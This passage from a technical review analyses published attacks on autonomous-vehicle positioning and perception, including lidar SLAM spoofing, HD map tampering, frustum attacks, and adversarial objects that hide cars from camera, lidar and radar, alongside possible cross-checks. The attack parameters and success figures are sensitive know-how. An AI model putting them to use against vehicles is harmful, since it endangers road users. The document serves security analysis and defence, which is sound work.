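Lidar positioning also has weaknesses. Many systems compare each scan with the previous one and build a map as they go, a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). Fukunaga and Sugawara (2024), in *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM*, measured how many false points a laser could add to a stationary lidar outdoors. Their fitted curve falls from about 49 points at 5 metres to 5 at 40 metres. They then used these numbers in a simulated drive.

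The simulated attack lasted 5 metres of driving, less than half a second. The false points lay behind the vehicle, outside the area its obstacle detector covered. The estimated x and y positions barely changed at first, but the SLAM software mapped the road with the wrong slope. Small errors accumulated after the attack ended, and the estimated position drifted 5 metres to one side over about 125 metres. The planned path changed by 3 degrees, enough to take the vehicle into the opposite lane after 35 metres.

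The simulation gave the vehicle no satellite or inertial data, so it represents a worst case. A check on mapped objects might have detected the drift early. At 1 metre of sideways error, the camera would show every sign a metre from its mapped position. Fukunaga and Sugawara suggest an even simpler check with a tilt sensor. In one of their longer attacks, the map showed a descent of 5 metres over 100 metres as a climb, and a tilt sensor could reveal that error without any map.

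*SLAMSpoof* (2025) later reported the first real-world attack on a lidar robot's positioning during long-distance travel. Nagata and colleagues note that earlier attacks had succeeded mainly in places with few landmarks, and they designed D-SLAMSpoof to work elsewhere too. They simulated it at 100 places on each of three courses, with three SLAM programs. On average, it caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for an older attack.

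D-SLAMSpoof was also tested physically on a sensor rig indoors, with a reported success rate of nearly 100%. The 100 trials for each recording were repeated runs of the software on the same data with different random starting values, not separate attacks. The rate therefore measures how reliably the software failed on those recordings.

### Finding an independent position

ISD-SLAM, a defence by Nagata and colleagues, compares the lidar and inertial estimates of direction and speed. It raises an alarm when the weighted sum of the two differences exceeds a threshold. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the errors caused by spoofing. After an alarm, it discards the lidar position and relies on inertial data until the attack ends, then restarts lidar positioning.

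As with CARLO, the 96% comes from data that contain attacks, so it gives no false alarm rate for ordinary driving. Good weights are also hard to choose when the route is unknown. Inertial drift is another limit. Fukunaga and Sugawara cite an error of about 2 metres after 30 seconds for a highly accurate unit. Nagata and colleagues cite 0.29 metres as enough to take a vehicle out of its lane on an ordinary road, and the drift would pass that after about 11 seconds if the error grows with the square of time.

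Each time a camera recognises a mapped sign, it gives a fresh estimate of the vehicle's position, so errors do not build up as they do with an inertial unit. A vehicle could use the inertial unit to check its position from moment to moment and the signs to check it over longer stretches.

Cross-checking works only if the sources stay separate. If the software merges the satellite, lidar, inertial and camera positions into one, a false source may pull the merged position towards its own, which makes comparing the merged position with each source less informative. Early sensor fusion has the same drawback.

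### Altering the map

A map attack can affect more vehicles than the other attacks, because many may download the same altered file. In *WIP: Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack. They widened one 57-metre section of lane at a junction in an HD map of a Tokyo district, then let Autoware plan and drive a path through it.

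The actual lane was 3 metres wide and the simulated car was 1.9 metres wide, which left 0.55 metres on each side. When the map gave the lane width as 3.5 metres, the driven path moved by up to 0.60 metres, and at 4.5 metres it moved by up to 1.10 metres. Both distances are averages of three runs. At 5 metres, the planned path became so unrealistic that the car stopped before reaching its destination. When the researchers extended the lane into the opposing one and added a false centre line, the car followed that line.

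A check on signs and poles would miss this attack, which left them in place. The camera might reveal it by detecting the real lane markings, but paint is often broken or absent at junctions. LaneGuard's threshold, an average gap of about 4.5 metres, is too loose to catch changes of around 1 metre. A check would need to compare the camera's lane with the HD map itself and use a much tighter limit.

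If an attacker deletes a sign from the map, every sensor detects an object that the map does not list, as if the sign were newly built. If the attacker adds a sign to the map, no sensor finds it, as if a real sign had been removed. If the attacker changes only a sign's stored speed limit, the sensors still find the sign where the map places it, and only the camera can read the real number. In all three cases the altered map looks like an outdated one. Comparing reports from many vehicles does not help to distinguish them, because the vehicles report the same mismatch in either case.

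Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues recommend digital signatures for map updates. A signature lets the vehicle verify who issued an update and whether anyone changed it in transit. It would stop an attacker who altered the file during download, but not one who had broken into the map company and could get a false map signed. It also wouldn't help if somebody put up a fake sign, mapping vehicles recorded it, and the company signed the resulting map.

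A vehicle could also keep the previous version of the map for a while. If its camera and lidar data match the old lane better than the new one, the operator would have reason to examine the update before sending it to more vehicles. After genuine roadworks are finished, the data should match the new lane better. None of the experiments tested this idea, and an update published before the road changes would cause false alarms.

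### What the pattern of errors reveals

When several mapped objects are in view, the way the sources disagree helps narrow down the cause. The table applies when the vehicle calculates its position without the suspected sensor.

| Corrupted input | Where the gaps appear | How they vary |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, by an attack that hides objects | In the lidar only, within one sector | They end at the edge of the sector |
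| Lidar clock | In the lidar only, for every fixed object | They grow with the vehicle's speed and vanish when it stops |
| Lidar mounting, by an innocent knock | In the lidar only, mostly sideways | They grow with distance to the object |
| Vehicle's position | In every sensor, for every mapped object | They are the same at all distances |
| Vehicle's heading | In every sensor, for every mapped object | They grow with distance to the object |
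| Map, at one sign or lane | In every sensor that can detect the feature | They affect only that feature and recur for other vehicles |

Two causes can still produce the same pattern. If an attacker shifts every object on a stretch of the map by 2 metres, the gaps look like those from a vehicle whose position is wrong by 2 metres. The gaps disappear at the end of the altered stretch, but a roadside attack on satellite positioning may also end there. A second vehicle that passes later using another supplier's map could help distinguish the two causes, because the false map entry would not affect it.

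A change of speed can also distinguish a sensor delay from a position error. At a steady 10 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds in all three sensors puts every mapped object 2 metres out of place, as would a position estimate that is 2 metres wrong along the road. When the vehicle slows to 5 metres per second, the gap caused by the delay shrinks to 1 metre, but the gap caused by a constant position error stays at 2 metres. The vehicle would have to compare the gaps before and after an ordinary change of speed, such as braking for a junction, and could not tell the two faults apart at constant speed.

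## Experiments that make several sensors agree on something untrue

An attack on one input creates a conflict that the cross-check can find, but a consistent attack on several sensors removes it. If the camera and lidar both report a car in an empty lane, a majority vote overrides the radar. If all three report the car, there is no disagreement to detect.

Researchers have tried to make several sensors agree on something untrue by adding false data where another sensor can't contradict it, by building one object that misleads several sensors, and by simulating a separate spoofer for each sensor.

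### What the false reports have to match

Suppose an attacker wants the vehicle to detect a stationary car 20 metres ahead. The false car is 1.8 metres wide, the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second. The sensors would have to report the following:

| Measurement | At the start | Half a second later | One second later |
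|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar: delay of the echo | 133 ns (20 m) | 100 ns (15 m) | 67 ns (10 m) |
| Camera: width of the car | 90 pixels | 120 pixels | 180 pixels |
| Camera: base of the car below the horizon | 75 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
| Radar: distance | 20 m | 15 m | 10 m |
| Radar: closing speed | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |

These values depend on one another. If the image stayed 90 pixels wide while the lidar distance fell to 10 metres, the car's calculated width would be only 0.9 metres. If the radar reported a closing speed of 10 metres per second while the distance stayed at 20 metres, its own measurements would conflict. The class has to match too, because a cluster of lidar points the size of a pedestrian does not fit a camera box labelled "car".

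A car that drives ahead at the vehicle's own speed is easier to imitate, because every distance and pixel count stays constant and the radar has to report a closing speed of zero. But the vehicle has less reason to brake for such a car.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan note that both false signals must arrive within the same fusion cycle, and that cameras typically take 10 to 30 images a second and lidars 10 to 20 scans. Khan and colleagues put the timing tolerance at roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds. In 50 milliseconds, a vehicle moves half a metre at 10 metres per second and 1.5 metres at 30. The attacker must also estimate where the camera and lidar sit relative to each other, or the two false signals will not line up.

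Hiding an object requires less of an attacker than faking one, because each sensor only has to miss it during the same few seconds. The attacker doesn't have to make a false size, class or speed match across the sensors.

### False lidar points in line with a real car

A single camera does not measure distance, so the box that software draws around a car in the image fits anything inside a pyramid that starts at the camera and widens with distance. A section of this pyramid is called a frustum. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* describes the frustum attack, which places false lidar points inside the frustum of a real car, but nearer or farther away than the car.

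Suppose a real car stands 20 metres ahead and the false points suggest a car at 27 metres in the same direction. The real car is 90 pixels wide in the image, and a car at 27 metres would be 67 pixels wide. Late-fusion software that projects the lidar's box into the image would find the smaller box inside the larger one. Width and height both shrink in proportion to distance, so if the camera is level with the car's roof, the overlap ratio is

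overlap = (nearer distance / farther distance)² = (20/27)² = 0.55

With a matching threshold of 0.5, the false car could be anywhere between 14.1 and 28.3 metres away and still match the camera's box.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated the attack on cars in the KITTI recordings. They varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and placed them from 10 metres in front of each car to 30 metres behind it. This gave over 75 million cases across seven detection programs, four of which combined camera and lidar. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres from the vehicle, at least one choice of number and placement produced a false object.

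That result is the best case for an attacker, who would have to choose a working combination in advance. But precision mattered little. A random cluster of points did about as well as the outline of a car, and the smallest number of points that worked averaged below 20 in most cases.

The attack can also make a real car appear to be in the wrong place. In one example, the researchers put 20 false points 7 metres behind a car that had returned 238 genuine ones. The program allowed only one object for each camera box and selected the false points, so the car appeared 7 metres farther away than it was. A vehicle that relied on this distance would brake too late.

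Existing defences did badly. At least 99.7% of the attacks that fooled the four fusion programs still worked when CARLO was running, because few laser pulses pass through a false object behind a real one. Shadow-Catcher missed between 58% and 91% of the attacks. It also rejected between 64% and 97% of real objects, far more than the 6.9% that Hau and colleagues had reported for its anomaly score. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the original tests, in which Shadow-Catcher was tuned on the test data and given the true positions of objects instead of an object detector's output. Its published accuracy may therefore be well above what it would achieve in a vehicle.

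The researchers then tested whether false objects would survive tracking over time. Their tracker used the same kind of chi-square test as the matching rule in the theory section, set to accept 99% of true matches. This test rejects sudden jumps in position but accepts a false position that drifts gradually. In a simulated junction, they added ten clusters over two seconds behind a car 35 metres away, placed so that the false car seemed to accelerate towards the vehicle. The tracker accepted eight of the ten and predicted a collision in just over a second. On a simulated motorway, five clusters in one second made a car ahead appear to pull away, which could cause adaptive cruise control to speed up.

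There is less physical evidence. The team used a real laser and an older lidar to place clusters of points at chosen distances behind a real car. The car moved in some tests, but the lidar and the laser stayed still. To test the effect on driving, the team altered recorded simulator data and ran Baidu's Apollo on it. Apollo braked hard for a false object in front of a real car.

### What could contradict the false distance

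The attack exploits a missing distance measurement, so the natural remedy is a second source of distance, such as radar, which the study did not test. In the example above, a working radar would report the real car at 20 metres. With a typical distance error of 0.2 metres, a gap of 7 metres could not be chance. On the motorway, the radar would also measure a relative speed of zero while the lidar track moved away. But if the car ahead were stationary, a radar that discards stationary returns would provide neither check.

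A stereo camera could help at short range. With lenses 12 centimetres apart, the disparity is 6.0 pixels at 20 metres and 4.4 at 27, a difference software could probably measure. For a real car at 60 metres and a false distance of 67, the disparities are 2.0 and 1.8 pixels, which are much harder to tell apart.

Whether a cross-check detects an attack also depends on which sensor it starts from. LIFE, a stereo defence, picks out points in the camera images and looks for matching lidar points. Hallyburton and colleagues argue, without running LIFE, that it would miss the frustum attack because it makes no comparison where the false points lie. The real car keeps its own lidar points, so a comparison that starts from the camera still finds a match. To detect the false points, a check would have to start from each lidar object and look for camera evidence at that distance.

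Even with a single camera, a car's apparent size could expose a large shift in distance, though not a small one. A car whose image is 90 pixels wide would have to be 2.4 metres wide at 27 metres, which is wider than an ordinary car. At 22 metres it would be 2.0 metres wide, which is plausible.

The map can help expose a false car only when the car appears in certain positions. A false car directly behind a real one hides nothing more than the real car already does, so no mapped pole can reveal it. A false car 14 metres away, in front of the real one, should cover 129 pixels instead of 90. Lane lines or pole bases still visible in the extra 19 pixels on each side would be evidence that the car is false.

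If the attacker chooses a mapped object instead of a car, the map supplies the missing distance. False points 7 metres behind the speed-limit sign might match the camera's view of the sign but would not match its mapped position.

### One printed object for camera and lidar

An attacker can hide an object from both camera and lidar by giving it a shape that misleads both sensors, which avoids having to synchronise separate devices. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* with a method called MSF-ADV. It starts with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and makes small changes to its surface. It then simulates how each version would appear to the camera and the lidar, and adjusts the shape until neither detection program recognises it. The method assumes that the attacker knows both programs in full.

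Cao and colleagues inserted the objects into 100 KITTI scenes and tested four combinations of camera and lidar programs from Apollo and Autoware. They counted a success only when both programs missed the object. The altered cones and benches succeeded in every scene, and the toy cars in 91% to 97%. Random dents of a similar average size hid a cone in only 8% of scenes, so the attack works mostly because of the optimised shape. Both programs may also occasionally miss an ordinary battered cone.

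Each physical test covered only part of the attack. The researchers drove a lidar-equipped vehicle around a printed 75-centimetre cube, and the lidar program detected it in one of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box. They no longer had the vehicle when they were ready to test both sensors, so they built a 1:6.67 scale model road and used a phone camera and a small lidar. The camera and lidar programs both missed the printed cone at 18 of 20 positions, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 68% to 99%. The positions correspond to distances of only 3 to 3.5 metres from a full-size vehicle.

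In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. These runs repeated one situation, so they show that the failure is reliable there, but not how often it would occur on other roads. Smoothing the input data, the best defence tested, reduced the attack's success rate in the KITTI scenes to 66%.

They did not test radar. They think it would make the attack harder, but note that an object's shape also affects its radar echo.

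### A car hidden from camera, lidar and radar

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, tested camera, lidar and radar on a full-size vehicle. Two small boards, about a quarter of a square metre in total, hid a parked car when drones held them near it. A printed pattern on the boards misled the camera program, their positions disturbed the lidar program, and a metal surface deflected part of the radar signal so that the car's echo fell below the detection threshold. As with MSF-ADV, the attacker needed full knowledge of the perception software.

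The team drove towards the car from 30 metres away to 5 metres away, in two locations. Without the boards, the lidar detected the car in 97% of 343 frames, the camera in 99% and the radar in all of them. With the boards, over 351 frames, the rates were 4%, 7% and zero. In 90% of the frames, all three sensors missed the car. The few detections came late:

| Distance to the car | Lidar | Camera | Radar | At least one sensor |
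|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 5–10 m | 9% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

A vehicle at 10 metres per second needs about 7 metres to stop under hard braking, plus the distance it covers while its software confirms the object. A detection in one frame out of four inside the last 10 metres is therefore probably too late. When Zhu and colleagues passed the perception results to Apollo's planning software, the planned drive ended in a collision at both locations.

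The success rate was similar at speeds from 5 to 20 mph. Another test disguised the boards as advertising on the car itself. Detection rates over 138 frames were 6% for lidar, 1% for the camera and zero for radar. Hundreds of frames from repeated drives past the same car are strongly correlated. The experiment shows that the attack is physically possible in places the attacker has prepared for, but it doesn't give a success rate for arbitrary roads, cars or radars.

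This is the worst result in any of these experiments for a cross-check that compares lists of detected objects, because all three lists show an empty lane. The raw data may be more useful. The boards were much smaller than the car, so many laser pulses presumably still bounced off it, and the lidar program failed to classify those points as a car. A check could test whether something solid occupies the lane, whatever its class. The same applies to the printed cone, but neither study tested such a check.

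### Why it matters whether the hidden object is on the map

Suppose the boards hid a mapped bollard at the edge of the lane instead of a car. The sensors would agree that nothing was there, but the map would still list the bollard, so the vehicle would have a mismatch to investigate. A vehicle that adds mapped objects to its perception results, as in Baidu's later patent, would also keep clear of the bollard.

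The mismatch would not prove an attack, since it would look the same if a council had removed a bollard. Checking again the next day, as the fleet section suggested, might mislead the operator, because that test assumes that most attacks end quickly, and a board disguised as advertising can stay in place for weeks. The operator would have to send a person, or a vehicle with different perception software. Different software could also be fooled, since Cao and colleagues' altered toy cars succeeded about 75% of the time against programs they had not been designed to fool.

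If the map doesn't list an object, a failure to detect that object causes no mismatch. The objects hidden in both studies were unmapped, because an attacker brings the altered cone to the road and no map lists a parked car. A direct comparison with the map would not have detected any of these attacks.

The map could still reveal a hidden car indirectly, because the car blocks mapped poles and lane lines from view. A cone is too small for this to work. If a cone half a metre wide and one metre high stands in the middle of the lane, 20 metres ahead of a camera mounted 1.5 metres above the road, it hides a strip of road at most 1.5 metres wide, which does not reach the lane lines.

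### Two simulated spoofers aimed at one place

*Cross-Modal Phantom* describes the opposite attack, which creates a false object that appears in both camera and lidar data. Khan and Hasan propose projecting infrared light to make the camera detect an object while a second device injects matching points into the lidar data. They simulated the intended results by pasting images of cars and pedestrians into KITTI scenes and adding lidar points at matching positions, 20 to 40 metres ahead.

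The detection program accepted 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, or 85.5% overall. A false object counted as accepted if the program gave it the right class, a confidence above 0.5 and a box that overlapped the chosen place. The average confidence was 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians, so many of the pedestrians only just passed.

These figures probably don't measure an attack on two sensors. The detection program was PointPillars, which was designed for lidar data alone and which Hallyburton and colleagues list as lidar-only. Khan and Hasan describe a version that attaches information from the image to each lidar point, but they report no control in which the lidar points were added without the image. In one of the paper's figures, they attribute the detection of a false pedestrian to the injected lidar points.

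Without a test of the false lidar points alone, the 85.5% success rate doesn't show how much the matching image contributed. If the points alone succeeded in 5% of scenes, the image would account for most of the success rate. If they succeeded in 85%, the image would have contributed almost nothing, and the experiment would show only that a lidar detector identifies convincing clusters of points as objects. A good test would compare the image alone, the points alone and both together. It would also shift one of them by half a metre, or by 50 milliseconds, to measure how closely they must match.

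The attack was only simulated, on the assumption that both devices work perfectly. In their survey, Khan and colleagues list the problems that the simulation leaves out: infrared light weakens with distance, cameras in cars filter most of it out, strong light can saturate the image, and false lidar pulses need exact timing. The timing is even harder to get right against newer lidars that vary their pulse timing.

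Khan and Hasan's example projects the pattern onto a surface such as the road, which also creates a geometric problem. To a camera mounted at 1.5 metres, the head of a 1.7-metre pedestrian should appear above the horizon, where a flat road never appears. To imitate a chest 1 metre up and 20 metres from the camera, the projector would have to draw it on the road 60 metres from the camera. As the vehicle moves, that patch of road shifts in the image more slowly than a real chest would, so the projector would have to correct the picture continuously. A wall or the back of a lorry would be a better screen, but the attacker would need one in the right place.

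The simulation used single scenes, so it did not test whether tracking would reject the false object. It also included no radar or map. A working radar would report an empty lane. A majority vote would overrule the radar, but a check that counts disagreements over time should still raise an alarm.

### The dispute over redundancy

Cao and colleagues set out the argument for redundancy before challenging it. As long as at least one sensor is not under attack, some method of fusion could rely on that sensor and get the right answer. Two studies give this some support. In the frustum study, ordinary lidar spoofing mostly failed against camera-lidar fusion. Zhu and colleagues simulated an earlier attack that put a printed object on a car's roof. Across 100 scenes, the camera detected the car in 1% and the lidar in 51%, but the radar detected it in all of them, so the attack never succeeded if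 detection by one sensor was enough.

Coordinating separate attacks is also difficult in practice. Zhu and colleagues say that keeping existing attacks on all three sensors synchronised is "almost mission impossible".

The other side argues that sensors share weaknesses. Redundancy that protects very well against unrelated faults can be almost useless when one cause affects every sensor. Cao and colleagues' cone and Zhu and colleagues' boards need no synchronisation, because each is a single physical cause that acts on all the sensors at once. Without the boards, the lidar missed 3% of frames and the camera 1%. If those misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same frame about once in 3,300. With the boards, both missed the same frame at least nine times in ten.

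Fusion software can also fail to make full use of redundant sensors. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked camera-lidar fusion through the camera alone, which they describe as the less important sensor but the more affordable one to attack. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much several fusion programs depended on each sensor by measuring how much an attack aimed mainly at that sensor changed the final confidence. One program that used all three sensors depended 72% on the camera and only 9% on radar. A late-fusion program, which combined separate detections, depended much more evenly on lidar (37%), the camera (35%) and radar (28%). This supports keeping separate object lists, as a cross-check requires, although the boards could defeat late fusion too.

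Part of the disagreement comes from treating redundancy as one thing. Its value depends on how many sensors must report an object before the vehicle accepts it:

| Rule for accepting an object | Sensors to deceive to create a false object | Sensors to deceive to hide a real object |
|---|---|---|
| One of three sensors is enough | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three must agree | 2 | 2 |
| All three must agree | 3 | 1 |

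A rule that makes it harder to hide an object makes it easier to fake one, and vice versa. Zhu and colleagues hid objects under the first rule, which is the hardest to beat with that kind of attack. Under the same rule, an attacker needs only a laser aimed at the lidar to create the false car in the street.

On the present evidence, the claim that redundancy makes attacks impractical is wrong for hidden objects, at least where the attacker knows the software and can prepare the place. The claim is more plausible for false objects. The frustum attack needs a real car in the camera image for the false object to hide behind, and Khan and Hasan's attack on open road has been shown only in simulation. But the shortage of successful attacks is weak evidence of safety, because few researchers have tried. Of the 48 studies in the survey by Khan and colleagues, only seven attacked multi-sensor fusion,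 and several of those did so through a single sensor. The survey also found that researchers often recommend fusion as a defence without testing it against the attack they describe.

### What the map adds against a consistent false object

Checking positions against the map can rule out some false objects. A car that appears to drive out of a building, or to float above the mapped road surface, is probably false. Hallyburton and colleagues mention map-aided tracking as a way to reject such objects. An attacker can avoid this check by placing the false object at a plausible position in a lane.

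A better test, described earlier, is to look for lane lines and pole bases that a real car would cover. Projected light does not hide a pole farther away, though a pasted image like those in Khan and Hasan's simulation does. Because a two-sensor attack may have fooled the camera, the vehicle should preferably run this test with another camera in a different position, or with lidar returns from beyond the reported car.

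A few detected poles may not be enough to show that a reported car is probably false, because real cars are far more common than false ones. Suppose that one in a million cars reported by both camera and lidar is false. In the earlier example, each mapped pole detected behind a reported car multiplied the odds that the car was false by 45. Three such poles would raise the probability from one in a million to only about 8%, and four would raise it to 80%. These figures assume that the poles' errors are independent, but a single error in the vehicle's estimated position could affect them all.

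Even an 80% chance that the report is false would not justify driving on. If hitting a real car is 1,000 times as bad as braking for a false one, the vehicle should ignore the report only when the odds that it is false exceed 1,000 to one. Reaching those odds would take six independent poles, more than a car in the lane would usually hide.

When several sensors detect the same fake car, its absence from the map does not help to expose it, because real parked cars, pedestrians, fallen loads and broken-down lorries are not on the map either. These are the obstacles that the vehicle most needs to avoid, and a rule that dismissed unmapped objects would make the vehicle run into them.

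A vehicle with enough time can brake moderately while it checks whether a reported obstacle is real. At 10 metres per second, braking at 3 metres per second squared stops it within 17 metres, so it can start to slow for a car reported 20 metres ahead and keep checking as it approaches. If the checks suggest that the car is not real, the vehicle has lost a few seconds. At 25 metres per second on a motorway, the same braking takes 104 metres. If a false car appears 40 metres ahead, the vehicle must either brake at almost 8 metres per second squared with traffic behind it or ignore an obstacle that two sensors report.
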